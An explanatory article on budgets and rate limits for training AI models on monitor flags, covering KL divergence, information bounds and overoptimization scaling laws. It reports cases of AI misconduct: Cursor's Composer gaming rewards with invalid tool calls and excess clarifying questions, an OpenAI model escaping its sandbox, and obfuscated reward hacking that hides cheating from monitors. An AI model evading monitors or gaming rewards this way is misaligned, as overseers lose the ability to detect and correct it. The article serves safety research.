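# Limits on Training AI Models with Monitor Flags: Optimization Budgets and Rate Limits

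## How flags become updates, and what can be limited

Companies that deploy AI models often run a second program, called a monitor, to watch for misbehaviour. The monitor may be another language model that reads what the first model writes and does, or a small classifier (a probe) that reads the first model's internal activity. It raises a flag when a task run or an output looks like misbehaviour. The company can then stop the run, ask a person to look at it, or train the model on the flag to make the behaviour less frequent. A flag-triggered update is any change that a company makes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because of one or more flags.

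Every monitor misses some misbehaviour, so training that punishes only what the monitor catches can produce a model that misbehaves in the ways the monitor misses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One possible remedy is to limit the updates by making them less often, making each one smaller, or stopping after a fixed number. How much these limits can help depends on how a flag turns into a change in the weights.

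### From a flag to a new model

The deployed model carries out tasks for users, and the monitor reads the runs and flags some of them. The developer turns the flagged runs into training data, a training program adjusts the weights, and the developer tests and deploys the new version. The monitor then starts reading runs from a slightly different model.

Flags most often become training data through reinforcement learning, in which each run gets a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simple example from Tab, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. A suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing scores 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward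 only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and training pushes the model towards that threshold without anyone writing it in as a rule. A penalty for flags works the same way, except that a monitor's flag lowers the reward instead of a user's rejection.

The developer can also fine-tune the model on corrected examples, which are flagged runs that a person or another model has rewritten as they should have gone. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

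Even within reinforcement learning, a flag can enter training in several ways. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares three: a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty for any score above a threshold, and screening, which drops flagged runs from training. Screening reveals the least about the monitor and the proportional penalty reveals the most, because under that penalty a run that looks slightly less suspicious gets slightly more reward.

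What the monitor reads also matters. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, often openly, in text called the chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored an OpenAI model during training for two widespread ways of cheating on coding tests. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of the cheating, while one that read only the actions caught 60%. This makes the chain of thought tempting to train on, but training that made it less open would also make cheating harder to catch.

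The loop from flag to update can be slow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It restored access after training the model further, partly to help it remember instructions over long runs, and adding a monitor that reads whole runs. The incidents affected the model's weights only through the training that engineers chose to do.

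### A model updated every few hours

Cursor, the company behind Tab, runs a much faster loop for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could ship a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result. The gains in a live comparison were modest, with 2.28% more of the agent's edits staying in users' code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

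The rewards here come from users' reactions and not from a misbehaviour monitor, but the training works the same way, and Composer learned to game it at least twice. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Discarding examples is a form of screening, and a weakness of screening is that a model can learn to avoid penalties by getting its runs discarded.

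In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt at gaming becomes a kind of bug report. That seems right for gaming that shows up in something the company already tracks, such as the editing rate. The argument is less reassuring for evasion, a change after which the model still misbehaves but the monitor flags it less often, because successful evasion produces no report.

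### Two ways to avoid a flag

The example system is a hypothetical coding agent that completes 100,000 task runs a day and misbehaves in 1% of them. Its monitor flags 90% of the misbehaving runs (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good runs (the false positive rate). Each day, the monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 misbehaving runs and misses 100. It also flags 495 of the 99,000 good runs, so more than a third of the company's 1,395 daily flags are mistakes. The undetected misbehaviour rate is the share of all runs in which the agent misbehaves and the monitor misses it. It equals the misbehaviour rate times the share of misbehaving runs missed, which here is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%.

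Those error rates are close to what real monitors achieve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a classifier that checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. In a later test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%. These figures are per action, and a run may contain many actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of good actions and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of runs made up of 50 good actions. A false positive rate of 0.5% per run is therefore a fairly demanding standard for long tasks.

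Now suppose the company penalizes flags. Write *r* for the average reward that some kind of run earns from the task itself, λ for the size of the penalty, and *t* for the chance that the monitor flags a run of that kind. The average reward is then

*r* − λ*t*

and training shifts the model towards whatever kinds of run score highest. One way to a better score is good behaviour, for which *t* is only 0.005. Another is a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor rarely recognizes, for which *t* is also low. Nothing in the formula tells the two apart.

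How strongly training favours the second route depends on the pattern of the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor misses a random 10% of misbehaviour, every kind of cheating has the same 90% chance of being penalised, and disguise doesn't help. If it always misses the same 10%, such as cheating that comes with a reassuring explanation, that kind of cheating goes unpunished and training favours it. Wong and colleagues tested this with artificial monitors whose errors were random. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the real ones made errors that a model could learn to exploit. A monitor's true positive rate before training is therefore a weak guide to what happens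 during training.

The outcomes can look identical to the company. Suppose the updates continue until the example system's monitor raises no correct flags. The model may have replaced all the misbehaviour the monitor used to catch with good behaviour, only learned to hide it, or done some of each.

| Runs per day | Before updates | Flagged misbehaviour became good behaviour | Flagged misbehaviour became evasive |
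|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving runs | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| False flags | 495 | about 500 | 495 |
| Missed misbehaviour | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Undetected misbehaviour rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

Either way, the company's flags fall from 1,395 a day to about 500, and checking those 500 by hand will show that they are all mistakes. Only a search for misbehaviour among the unflagged runs would distinguish the two cases. The rate could also fall outside the two extremes. Good behaviour may spread to the kinds of run that the monitor misses, which would bring the rate below 0.1%. If cheating earns more than honest work, evasive cheating could grow well past 1%.

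Experimental results fall in between. Baker and colleagues rewarded an agent only when it passed its tests without triggering a monitor of its chain of thought. The agent cheated less than one trained without the monitor, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. They call this result obfuscated reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, advises developers against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It also reports that light pressure made the agent more capable and better behaved. This second finding is the reason to consider limits, since it suggests that a moderate amount of this training may be worthwhile.

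### Frequency, size and total

A developer can limit how often flag-triggered updates happen, how large each one is, and how many updates or flags it uses in total. A rate limit caps how often the updates happen, while an optimization budget caps the total training pressure against one monitor before the developer replaces or revalidates it.

A rate limit mainly gives people time to search unflagged runs for evasion before the next update. Composer's five-hour cycle allows almost five updates a day, which leaves little time for this, while a weekly limit leaves plenty. A weekly limit also means fewer rounds in which a new version tries slightly different behaviour and training reinforces whatever the monitor missed. The drawback is that misbehaviour continues while an update waits, and the example system would produce 7,000 misbehaving runs in a week. Blocking can prevent some of the harm,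 because a monitor can stop a bad action without any change to the weights.

A rate limit alone, though, does not reduce the pressure. The example system would collect 9,765 flags in a week, and a single weekly update could use them all. That update might even do more harm than daily updates would. One reason Jackson and colleagues give for updating quickly is that they want the training data to come from the current version of the model. They warn that stale data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The warning applies most to updates that are both rare and large, because the model moves far from the version that produced the data while training continues on the same runs. A rare, small update on fresh runs largely avoids the problem.

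Limiting the size of each update addresses this more directly. The usual measure of size is KL divergence, which is how far the model's output probabilities have moved. A developer can keep it small by training for fewer steps or changing the weights less at each step. A kind of evasion that was rare before a small update should still be fairly rare after it. The limit slows good changes as much as bad ones, and many small updates can still add up to a large one.

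The developer can also make the penalty itself lighter, but that is a different sort of limit and it has a floor. If λ is too small, open cheating still scores better than honest work and the update achieves nothing. Wong and colleagues ran into trouble on both sides: light, infrequent penalties left the cheating in place, and heavy or frequent ones encouraged evasion. ("Frequent" here refers to the share of runs that the monitor penalizes, which depends on its threshold. It has no bearing on how many updates a company ships in a week.)

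A cap on the total number of updates comes closest to limiting the accumulated pressure against one monitor, which is what matters, provided that each update also has a maximum size. The rate limit then determines only how soon the budget runs out. Thirty updates would last a little over six days at Composer's fastest pace, and thirty weeks at one a week. The argument for such a cap is that Baker and colleagues saw penalizing flags help early in training but produce hidden cheating later. They note that a developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop in time. Outside an experiment there is usually no such measure, so the developer has to estimate where to set the cap.

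The unit used to count the budget also matters. A budget of 10,000 flags would last the example system about a week at the initial rate, but the mix of correct and false flags changes as the updates take effect. Once the correct flags have fallen from 900 a day to 90, the monitor still raises about 500 false ones a day, so roughly 85% of the remaining budget goes to penalizing good behaviour that looks bad. Checking flags by hand before training on them would help with this, but not with the misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

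Flags may put pressure on a model even when they are not used to update it. During OpenAI's own training runs, Baker and colleagues used flags to decide which bugs in the training environments to fix first, but never to penalise the model. The team was therefore closing loopholes that the monitor could detect and leaving open any that it could not. They acknowledge that this could slowly favour hidden cheating, although they had found no evidence that it did. A budget that counts only penalties and corrected examples would miss this pressure.

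## How training pressure is measured

A budget for training pressure needs a unit. Flags and updates are easy to count, but the counts measure pressure poorly because updates vary in size and a developer can train on the same flag repeatedly. Researchers mostly use KL divergence, which measures how far the updated model has moved from a fixed earlier version, called the reference model. A developer could also measure how heavily the monitor's verdicts filter the training data, or how much information those verdicts carry.

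### Distance from the reference model

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Write *P*(*y*) for the probability that the updated model produces the output *y*, and *Q*(*y*) for the probability that the reference model produces it. Then

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In words, it is the average, over the updated model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

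Suppose a coding agent stuck on a hard bug keeps working half the time and rewrites the failing test the other half. After an update, it keeps working 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the updated agent from the original is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the agent stopped rewriting tests altogether, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The order of the two models matters. Swapping them gives 0.51 nats in the 90% case and infinity in the case where the agent never rewrites tests, because the reference model does something that the updated model never does. Budgets normally put the updated model first, as here.

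A developer can sample runs from the updated model, compute the log probability of each run under both models, and average the difference, since a real agent has too many possible runs to sum over. For models that respond to prompts, developers usually also average over prompts. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats a cap on that average as a cap on "optimization pressure", which is close to what an optimization budget needs.

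### What it takes to remove the flags

The example system's monitor flags 1.395% of runs. Suppose the company discards those runs and fine-tunes the agent on the rest, and the new model reproduces the remaining runs in exactly their old proportions. Each of them becomes more likely by a factor of 1/0.98605, so the KL divergence is

−ln(0.98605) ≈ 0.014 nats

or about 0.02 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the general rule: keeping only the outputs in some set costs minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. In base 2, the same calculation gives selection bits, the logarithm of the number of candidates for each one kept. Keeping one run in eight is 3 bits of selection, while keeping 98.6 runs in every hundred is hardly any selection at all.

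This is also the least KL that can bring the flags to zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that, of all models whose outputs always pass a yes/no test, the closest to the original is the original with its failures removed. There is a matching formula for partial success. If the share of unflagged runs rises from *a* to *m*, the KL divergence is at least

*m* ln(*m*/*a*) + (1 − *m*) ln[(1 − *m*)/(1 − *a*)]

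For the example system, this gives the following minimums.

| Flags per day | Share of runs flagged | Minimum KL per run (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,395 | 1.395% | 0 |
| about 698 | 0.698% | 0.0022 |
| about 140 | 0.140% | 0.0094 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.0140 |

Halving the flags takes only about 15% of the KL that removing them all would take. These amounts are all very small, which makes it hard to set a budget. Even a cap of 1 nat is about 70 times what removing the flags requires, which leaves room for other changes, including evasion.

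Real training also usually moves a model further than necessary. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens and passes the test if the first token matches the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model is too simple to make the last token depend on the first, and under strong pressure to pass, it puts more than 99% of its probability on a single passing sequence. A coding agent might similarly avoid flags by handling every task in the same bland way, which would move it much further than 0.014 nats without making it more honest.

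### Picking the best of several runs

A developer can also have the model attempt each task several times and keep the attempt that scores best. This is best-of-*n* sampling, and the usual formula for its KL divergence from the original model is

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Keeping the better of two attempts gives 0.19 nats, and keeping the best of eight gives 1.20. The number grows slowly, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 attempts per task.

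Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, like the agent that either keeps working or rewrites the test. With eight attempts, the agent almost always produces at least one in which it keeps working. The formula gives 1.20 nats, but the true KL divergence is 0.67 and can never exceed 0.69, however many attempts the developer allows.

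For the formula to be exact, according to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), every output must have a different score and the scores must vary continuously. A real model has a finite number of outputs, so it can come very close to meeting these conditions but never fully meets them. Beirami and colleagues show that, when all scores are different, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for best-of-eight is at most about 0.0001 nats. Long agent runs are almost never identical, so the formula works well for them if the monitor gives each run a finely graded score.

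The formula greatly overstates the KL divergence for flags, because nearly all runs tie. Suppose the company runs each task twice, keeps an unflagged attempt if there is one, and breaks ties at random. The KL divergence is then about 0.013 nats, roughly a fifteenth of what the formula gives. With more attempts it approaches 0.014 nats but never exceeds it, because once the flagged runs are gone there is nothing left to select on. Ranking runs by the monitor's suspicion score has no such ceiling, because it keeps favouring lower scores even among unflagged runs. A company that switches from flags to scores may therefore apply far more pressure with the same monitor and the same number of runs.

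### When equal KL values mean different things

The same KL divergence, in nats, can reflect very different amounts of optimization, depending on the training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-*n* sampling with reinforcement learning, using the same reward models. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to produce a similar improvement, or a similar later decline from optimizing an imperfect score too hard. Best-of-*n* searches close to the original model, and its KL grows with the logarithm of *n*. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last one, and without a KL penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

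Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. A developer therefore can't simply apply a budget derived from best-of-*n* experiments to a system that uses reinforcement learning.

The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by how much the proxy reward had risen. The equivalent for the example system would be how much the flag rate had fallen. This is easy to measure and works for any training method, but it is no use as a safety measure by itself, because the flag rate falls whether the agent has improved or learned to evade the monitor.

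Averaging KL divergence over prompts can also hide a drastic change on a few of them. Suppose the example agent changes its behaviour on only one task in a thousand, say tasks that involve a particular payment system. On those tasks it used to cheat 1% of the time, or about one run a day, and now it cheats 99% of the time, or about 99 runs a day. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats on the affected tasks but 0.0045 nats averaged over all tasks, which is about a third of the minimum for removing the flags.

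*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an approximation for this kind of change. If a model behaves as before except that it now produces one output a fraction α of the time, and the reference model produced that output with a much smaller probability *q*, the KL divergence is about α ln(α/*q*). The result depends heavily on *q*. In one of the paper's examples, the output was a string of tokens so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats. A limit on KL is therefore good at ruling out behaviour that the reference model would almost never produce, but much weaker at preventing an increase in something it already does occasionally. In the example system, missed misbehaviour happens 100 times a day before any training, so a KL limit is much weaker at preventing an increase in it.

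Averaging also affects the 0.014-nat figure, which holds if every task has the same chance of a flag. If all the flags came from 2% of the tasks, removing the flags would take at least 0.024 nats on average across all tasks. The company doesn't choose which tasks users bring, so the agent would have to change a great deal on that 2%.

The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the expected divergences at each token the agent writes, so small shifts add up over a long run. Suppose the agent writes 50,000 tokens, and an update shifts its word choice by an average of 0.001 nats per token. Few people would notice the difference, but the total is 50 nats, more than 3,000 times the minimum for removing every flag. Most of the KL in a long run may reflect changes in wording.

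Dividing KL by the number of tokens can hide a large change in behavior. Suppose the agent makes one important decision per run, and an update raises its chance of cheating there from 1% to 99%. The KL for that decision is 4.5 nats, but averaged over a run of 50,000 tokens it is only 0.00009 nats per token, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Papers also differ on whether they report the total or the average. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, define KL as an average over the steps of a run. A developer who sets a budget in nats therefore has to specify which figure it limits. The budget is more informative if the developer also measures KL separately for different kinds of task and for the points in a run where the agent could cheat.

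### How much information flags carry

KL divergence describes the model that comes out of training. Another approach is to limit what goes in, by counting the information in the monitor's verdicts. *STRIDE* (2026) sets out the basic bound: a reward can give a model no more information than the reward's entropy, which is a measure of how unpredictable it is. For a yes/no verdict that comes out as a flag with probability *f*, the entropy in bits is

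*H* = −*f* log₂ *f* − (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*)

A verdict carries at most 1 bit of information on average, when flags and passes are equally common. With the flag rate *f* at 1.395%, the average is only 0.106 bits, because nearly every verdict is the expected pass. A day's 100,000 verdicts therefore carry at most about 10,600 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 200-word email.

Given the example monitor's error rates, about 5,600 of the 10,600 bits are information about whether the agent actually misbehaved. The other 5,000 or so reflect the monitor's mistakes, which training can exploit if they follow a pattern. Once no correct flags remain, about 500 false flags a day still carry up to 4,500 bits, almost none of them about real misbehaviour.

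The limit applies only to plain verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts the maximum at about 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of written feedback. In principle, one long written explanation of a flag, or a flagged run rewritten by hand, could carry more information than a whole day of the example monitor's verdicts. Real text contains much less than the maximum, but a budget in bits would still have to count corrected examples very differently from penalties.

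Even for plain verdicts, the 10,600-bit ceiling is loose. It treats every verdict as independent, but many flagged runs involve the same trick, and the tenth example of a trick adds less information than the first. Training also misses much of the available information. The ceiling stays the same however hard the company trains. Going over one day's flags ten times adds no new information, but it can change the model much more than going over them once. A more serious problem is that a model may need very few bits to change its behaviour.

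### How little is enough

Reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than ordinary training on text, in which the model learns from every token. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that it provides about one bit per attempt. On that estimate, a training run on competition mathematics, with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, supplied at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At the ceiling rate, the example system's verdicts would reach 320,000 bits in a month and 5.3 million bits in about 500 days.

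If reinforcement learning supplies little information, a small number of trainable weights should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. As predicted, the smallest version of LoRA did as well as training the whole model in reinforcement learning on mathematics, though it still had about 3 million trainable weights.

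In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion weights by adjusting just 13 numbers, which fixed random matrices spread across the network. Its accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the improvement came from choosing one of at most 2²⁰⁸ possible updates. The example monitor's verdicts could carry 208 bits in about 2,000 runs, or half an hour of traffic.

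Some of that gain may have been easy to get. In another set of results in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88% on these problems, and the 13 numbers added less than four points. The average over six maths benchmarks still rose from 40% to 50%. Finding the right update also took far more than 208 bits' worth of grading, since the model made about 90,000 attempts, slightly fewer than the example system's runs in a day. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models needed around ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models.

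Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed, and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, offers a similar explanation. The few bits in a reward all concern what training is trying to improve, whereas most of what a model learns from ordinary text is irrelevant to any given task. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large changes quickly, sometimes within ten steps, as long as the new behaviour is close to something the model can already do, but it can't teach a model a language from scratch.

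If this is right, a budget in bits may do little to prevent a model from learning evasion, because evasion is often close to what the model already does. The example agent misbehaves undetected 100 times a day, and training only has to make those kinds of run more common. None of the experiments involved a monitor, so they don't test this directly, but they make it hard to believe that 10,600 bits a day is a meaningful restriction. Larger models needed fewer trainable numbers in the work by Morris and colleagues, so the restriction probably gets weaker as models grow.

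A model can change even when the reward contains no useful information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) continued training a partly trained language model using random rewards. They also replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving only the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 training runs, accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%.

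The 68.5% is the most favourable result, and picking the best run is a form of selection. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among *N* runs adds at most log₂ *N* bits, or 5 bits for 32 runs. In a related experiment with two versions of the model, average gains ranged from 0.6 to 13.7 percentage points, and the more fully trained version gained more from the same answers and rewards. Because the rewards were pure noise, even an average gain of 13.7 points shows that the information in a reward limits only how much the model can learn from it about which answers are right, not how much the model's behaviour can change.

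An information budget and a count of correct flags would both record zero for training on random rewards. KL divergence would reflect the change, because the developer measures it on the updated model. KL divergence is therefore the better starting point for a budget, despite its problems with averages and long runs, as long as the developer keeps to one training method.

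## What reward-model overoptimization implies for a budget

A budget can be measured in KL divergence, but a developer still has to decide how many nats to allow. The best evidence comes from experiments on reward models, which score another model's answers. Developers usually train a reward model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and then train a chatbot to score well on it. The reward model imitates people's preferences imperfectly, so its score is only a proxy reward. Up to a point, training that raises the proxy reward also makes the answers better. Beyond that point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. A flag is a similarly imperfect proxy for misbehaviour, so the point where reward models start to fail is a natural first guess for an optimization budget.

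### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a large reward model (6 billion weights). They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

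One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored this answer above the correct one, a sponge, so gold reward is also an imperfect measure of answer quality.

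Single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *R* for the gain in gold reward, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The curves that fit best were

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it back. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. They don't expect the reinforcement learning formula to hold close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

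The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at

*d* = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln *d* − β, and the peak is at

*d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The paper plots the coefficients without listing their values, so the numbers here are illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, one standard deviation above its starting point. Reaching that peak takes about 147 attempts per task, and at 16 nats the gain is gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at about 20 nats, and the gain is gone at about 148 nats.

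The coefficients don't affect the shape of either curve relative to its peak. If *x* is the distance *d* divided by its value at the peak, the model achieves a fraction 2*x* − *x*² of the peak gain with best-of-*n* and *x*(1 − ln *x*) with reinforcement learning.

| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-*n* | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
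| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 16 | −800% | −155% |

The bottom row extrapolates the formulas a long way, but overshooting the ideal KL clearly loses more than undershooting it well before that point. Stopping at a quarter of the ideal loses 15% to 25% of the gain, while going to four times the ideal loses 39% of it with reinforcement learning and all of it with best-of-*n*. If the location of the peak is uncertain, it makes sense to aim below the estimate.

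The peak's location is especially uncertain for reinforcement learning because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. In the illustration above, lowering β by 20% moves the best-of-*n* peak from 4 nats to 6.25, but the reinforcement learning peak from 20 nats to 70. A small error in estimating β can therefore make the budget much too large or too small.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models are safer to optimize against. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit their results with the same α for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. They think β mostly reflects the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data.

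Ordinary noise can't explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Each rise in the proxy reward then brings a rise in the gold reward, on average, equal to a fixed fraction of it:

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

When there is a lot of noise, the fraction is small and most of the optimization is wasted, but the gold reward never falls. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that artificial monitors with random errors held up well in training. A budget matters most when the monitor's errors have a pattern.

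Proxies also became more robust when trained on more comparisons, but repeating the same comparisons didn't help. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times over left the gold reward unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave clearly better results. A company that wants to extend its budget by improving its monitor probably needs to label new runs rather than train more on the old ones.

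The size of the model under training made little difference, with a model of 6 billion weights peaking at almost the same KL as one of 1.2 billion. If that held generally, a company could keep its budget when it moved to a larger agent, but two sizes are weak evidence. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models, from the GPT-3 generation, were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

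Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty had no measurable benefit beyond stopping training sooner. At any given KL, the model trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than the one trained without it, but the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty can keep a model within a budget but doesn't make optimization within that budget any safer.

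"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives weak support for capping the size of each update as well as the total. The reinforcement learning algorithm in its experiments discourages large jumps away from a recent version of the model, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than a penalty on the distance from the original model. The paper doesn't explain why.

Replacing the proxy should extend the budget. If a developer divides training into *k* equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh data for each stage, the predicted gain is

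*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*)

which peaks at *k* times the original distance. In terms of KL the budget grows with the square of *k*, so four proxies in succession would allow 16 times as many nats as one. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. It also has to fail if the stages become too short. For monitors, the important assumption is that each replacement really corrects its predecessor's mistakes. A new monitor that misses the same misbehaviour doesn't earn a new budget.

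Training on flagged runs paired with corrected versions needs a budget too, even if the method has no separate reward model to overoptimize. Some methods learn directly from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such methods to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased, and many runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

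The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the same shape as the best-of-*n* curve, fitted them about equally well. The smallest model overoptimized soonest. This doesn't really conflict with the earlier finding about model size, because these methods use the model being trained as its own reward model, and small models make poor reward models.

### How much more data buys

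Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data behind a proxy but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues supply one. For a proxy trained on *M* comparisons and a budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

The formula comes from a simplified model with a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction *p* of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. Someone compares *M* pairs of answers without knowing which prompt will come up, and the trained model then uses the results to choose a relevant answer. *p* represents how well the data carries over from one prompt to another.

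Two limits apply to the gain, and the proof handles them separately. One comes from the budget. Before training, the model chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so the reward of its choice follows the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far a shift of *K* nats can raise the average. For every positive number *t*, the gain is at most

*K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2

and choosing *t* to make this as small as possible gives σ√(2*K*). This is where the square root in the curves comes from.

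The other limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and on average no more than 2*pM* of those are relevant to the prompt. The model knows nothing useful about the rest, so it can't do better than pick the best of the relevant answers that someone compared. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases, and the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)). Both limits hold at once, so the smaller one decides:

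gain ≤ σ√(2 min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this limit. It selects about √(2*M*) answers, compares every pair to rank them, then draws a random group of about *e*ᴷ relevant ones and takes the best. For large budgets and datasets, the result is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Noisy comparisons don't change the form of the law, though they affect the method's performance on small datasets.

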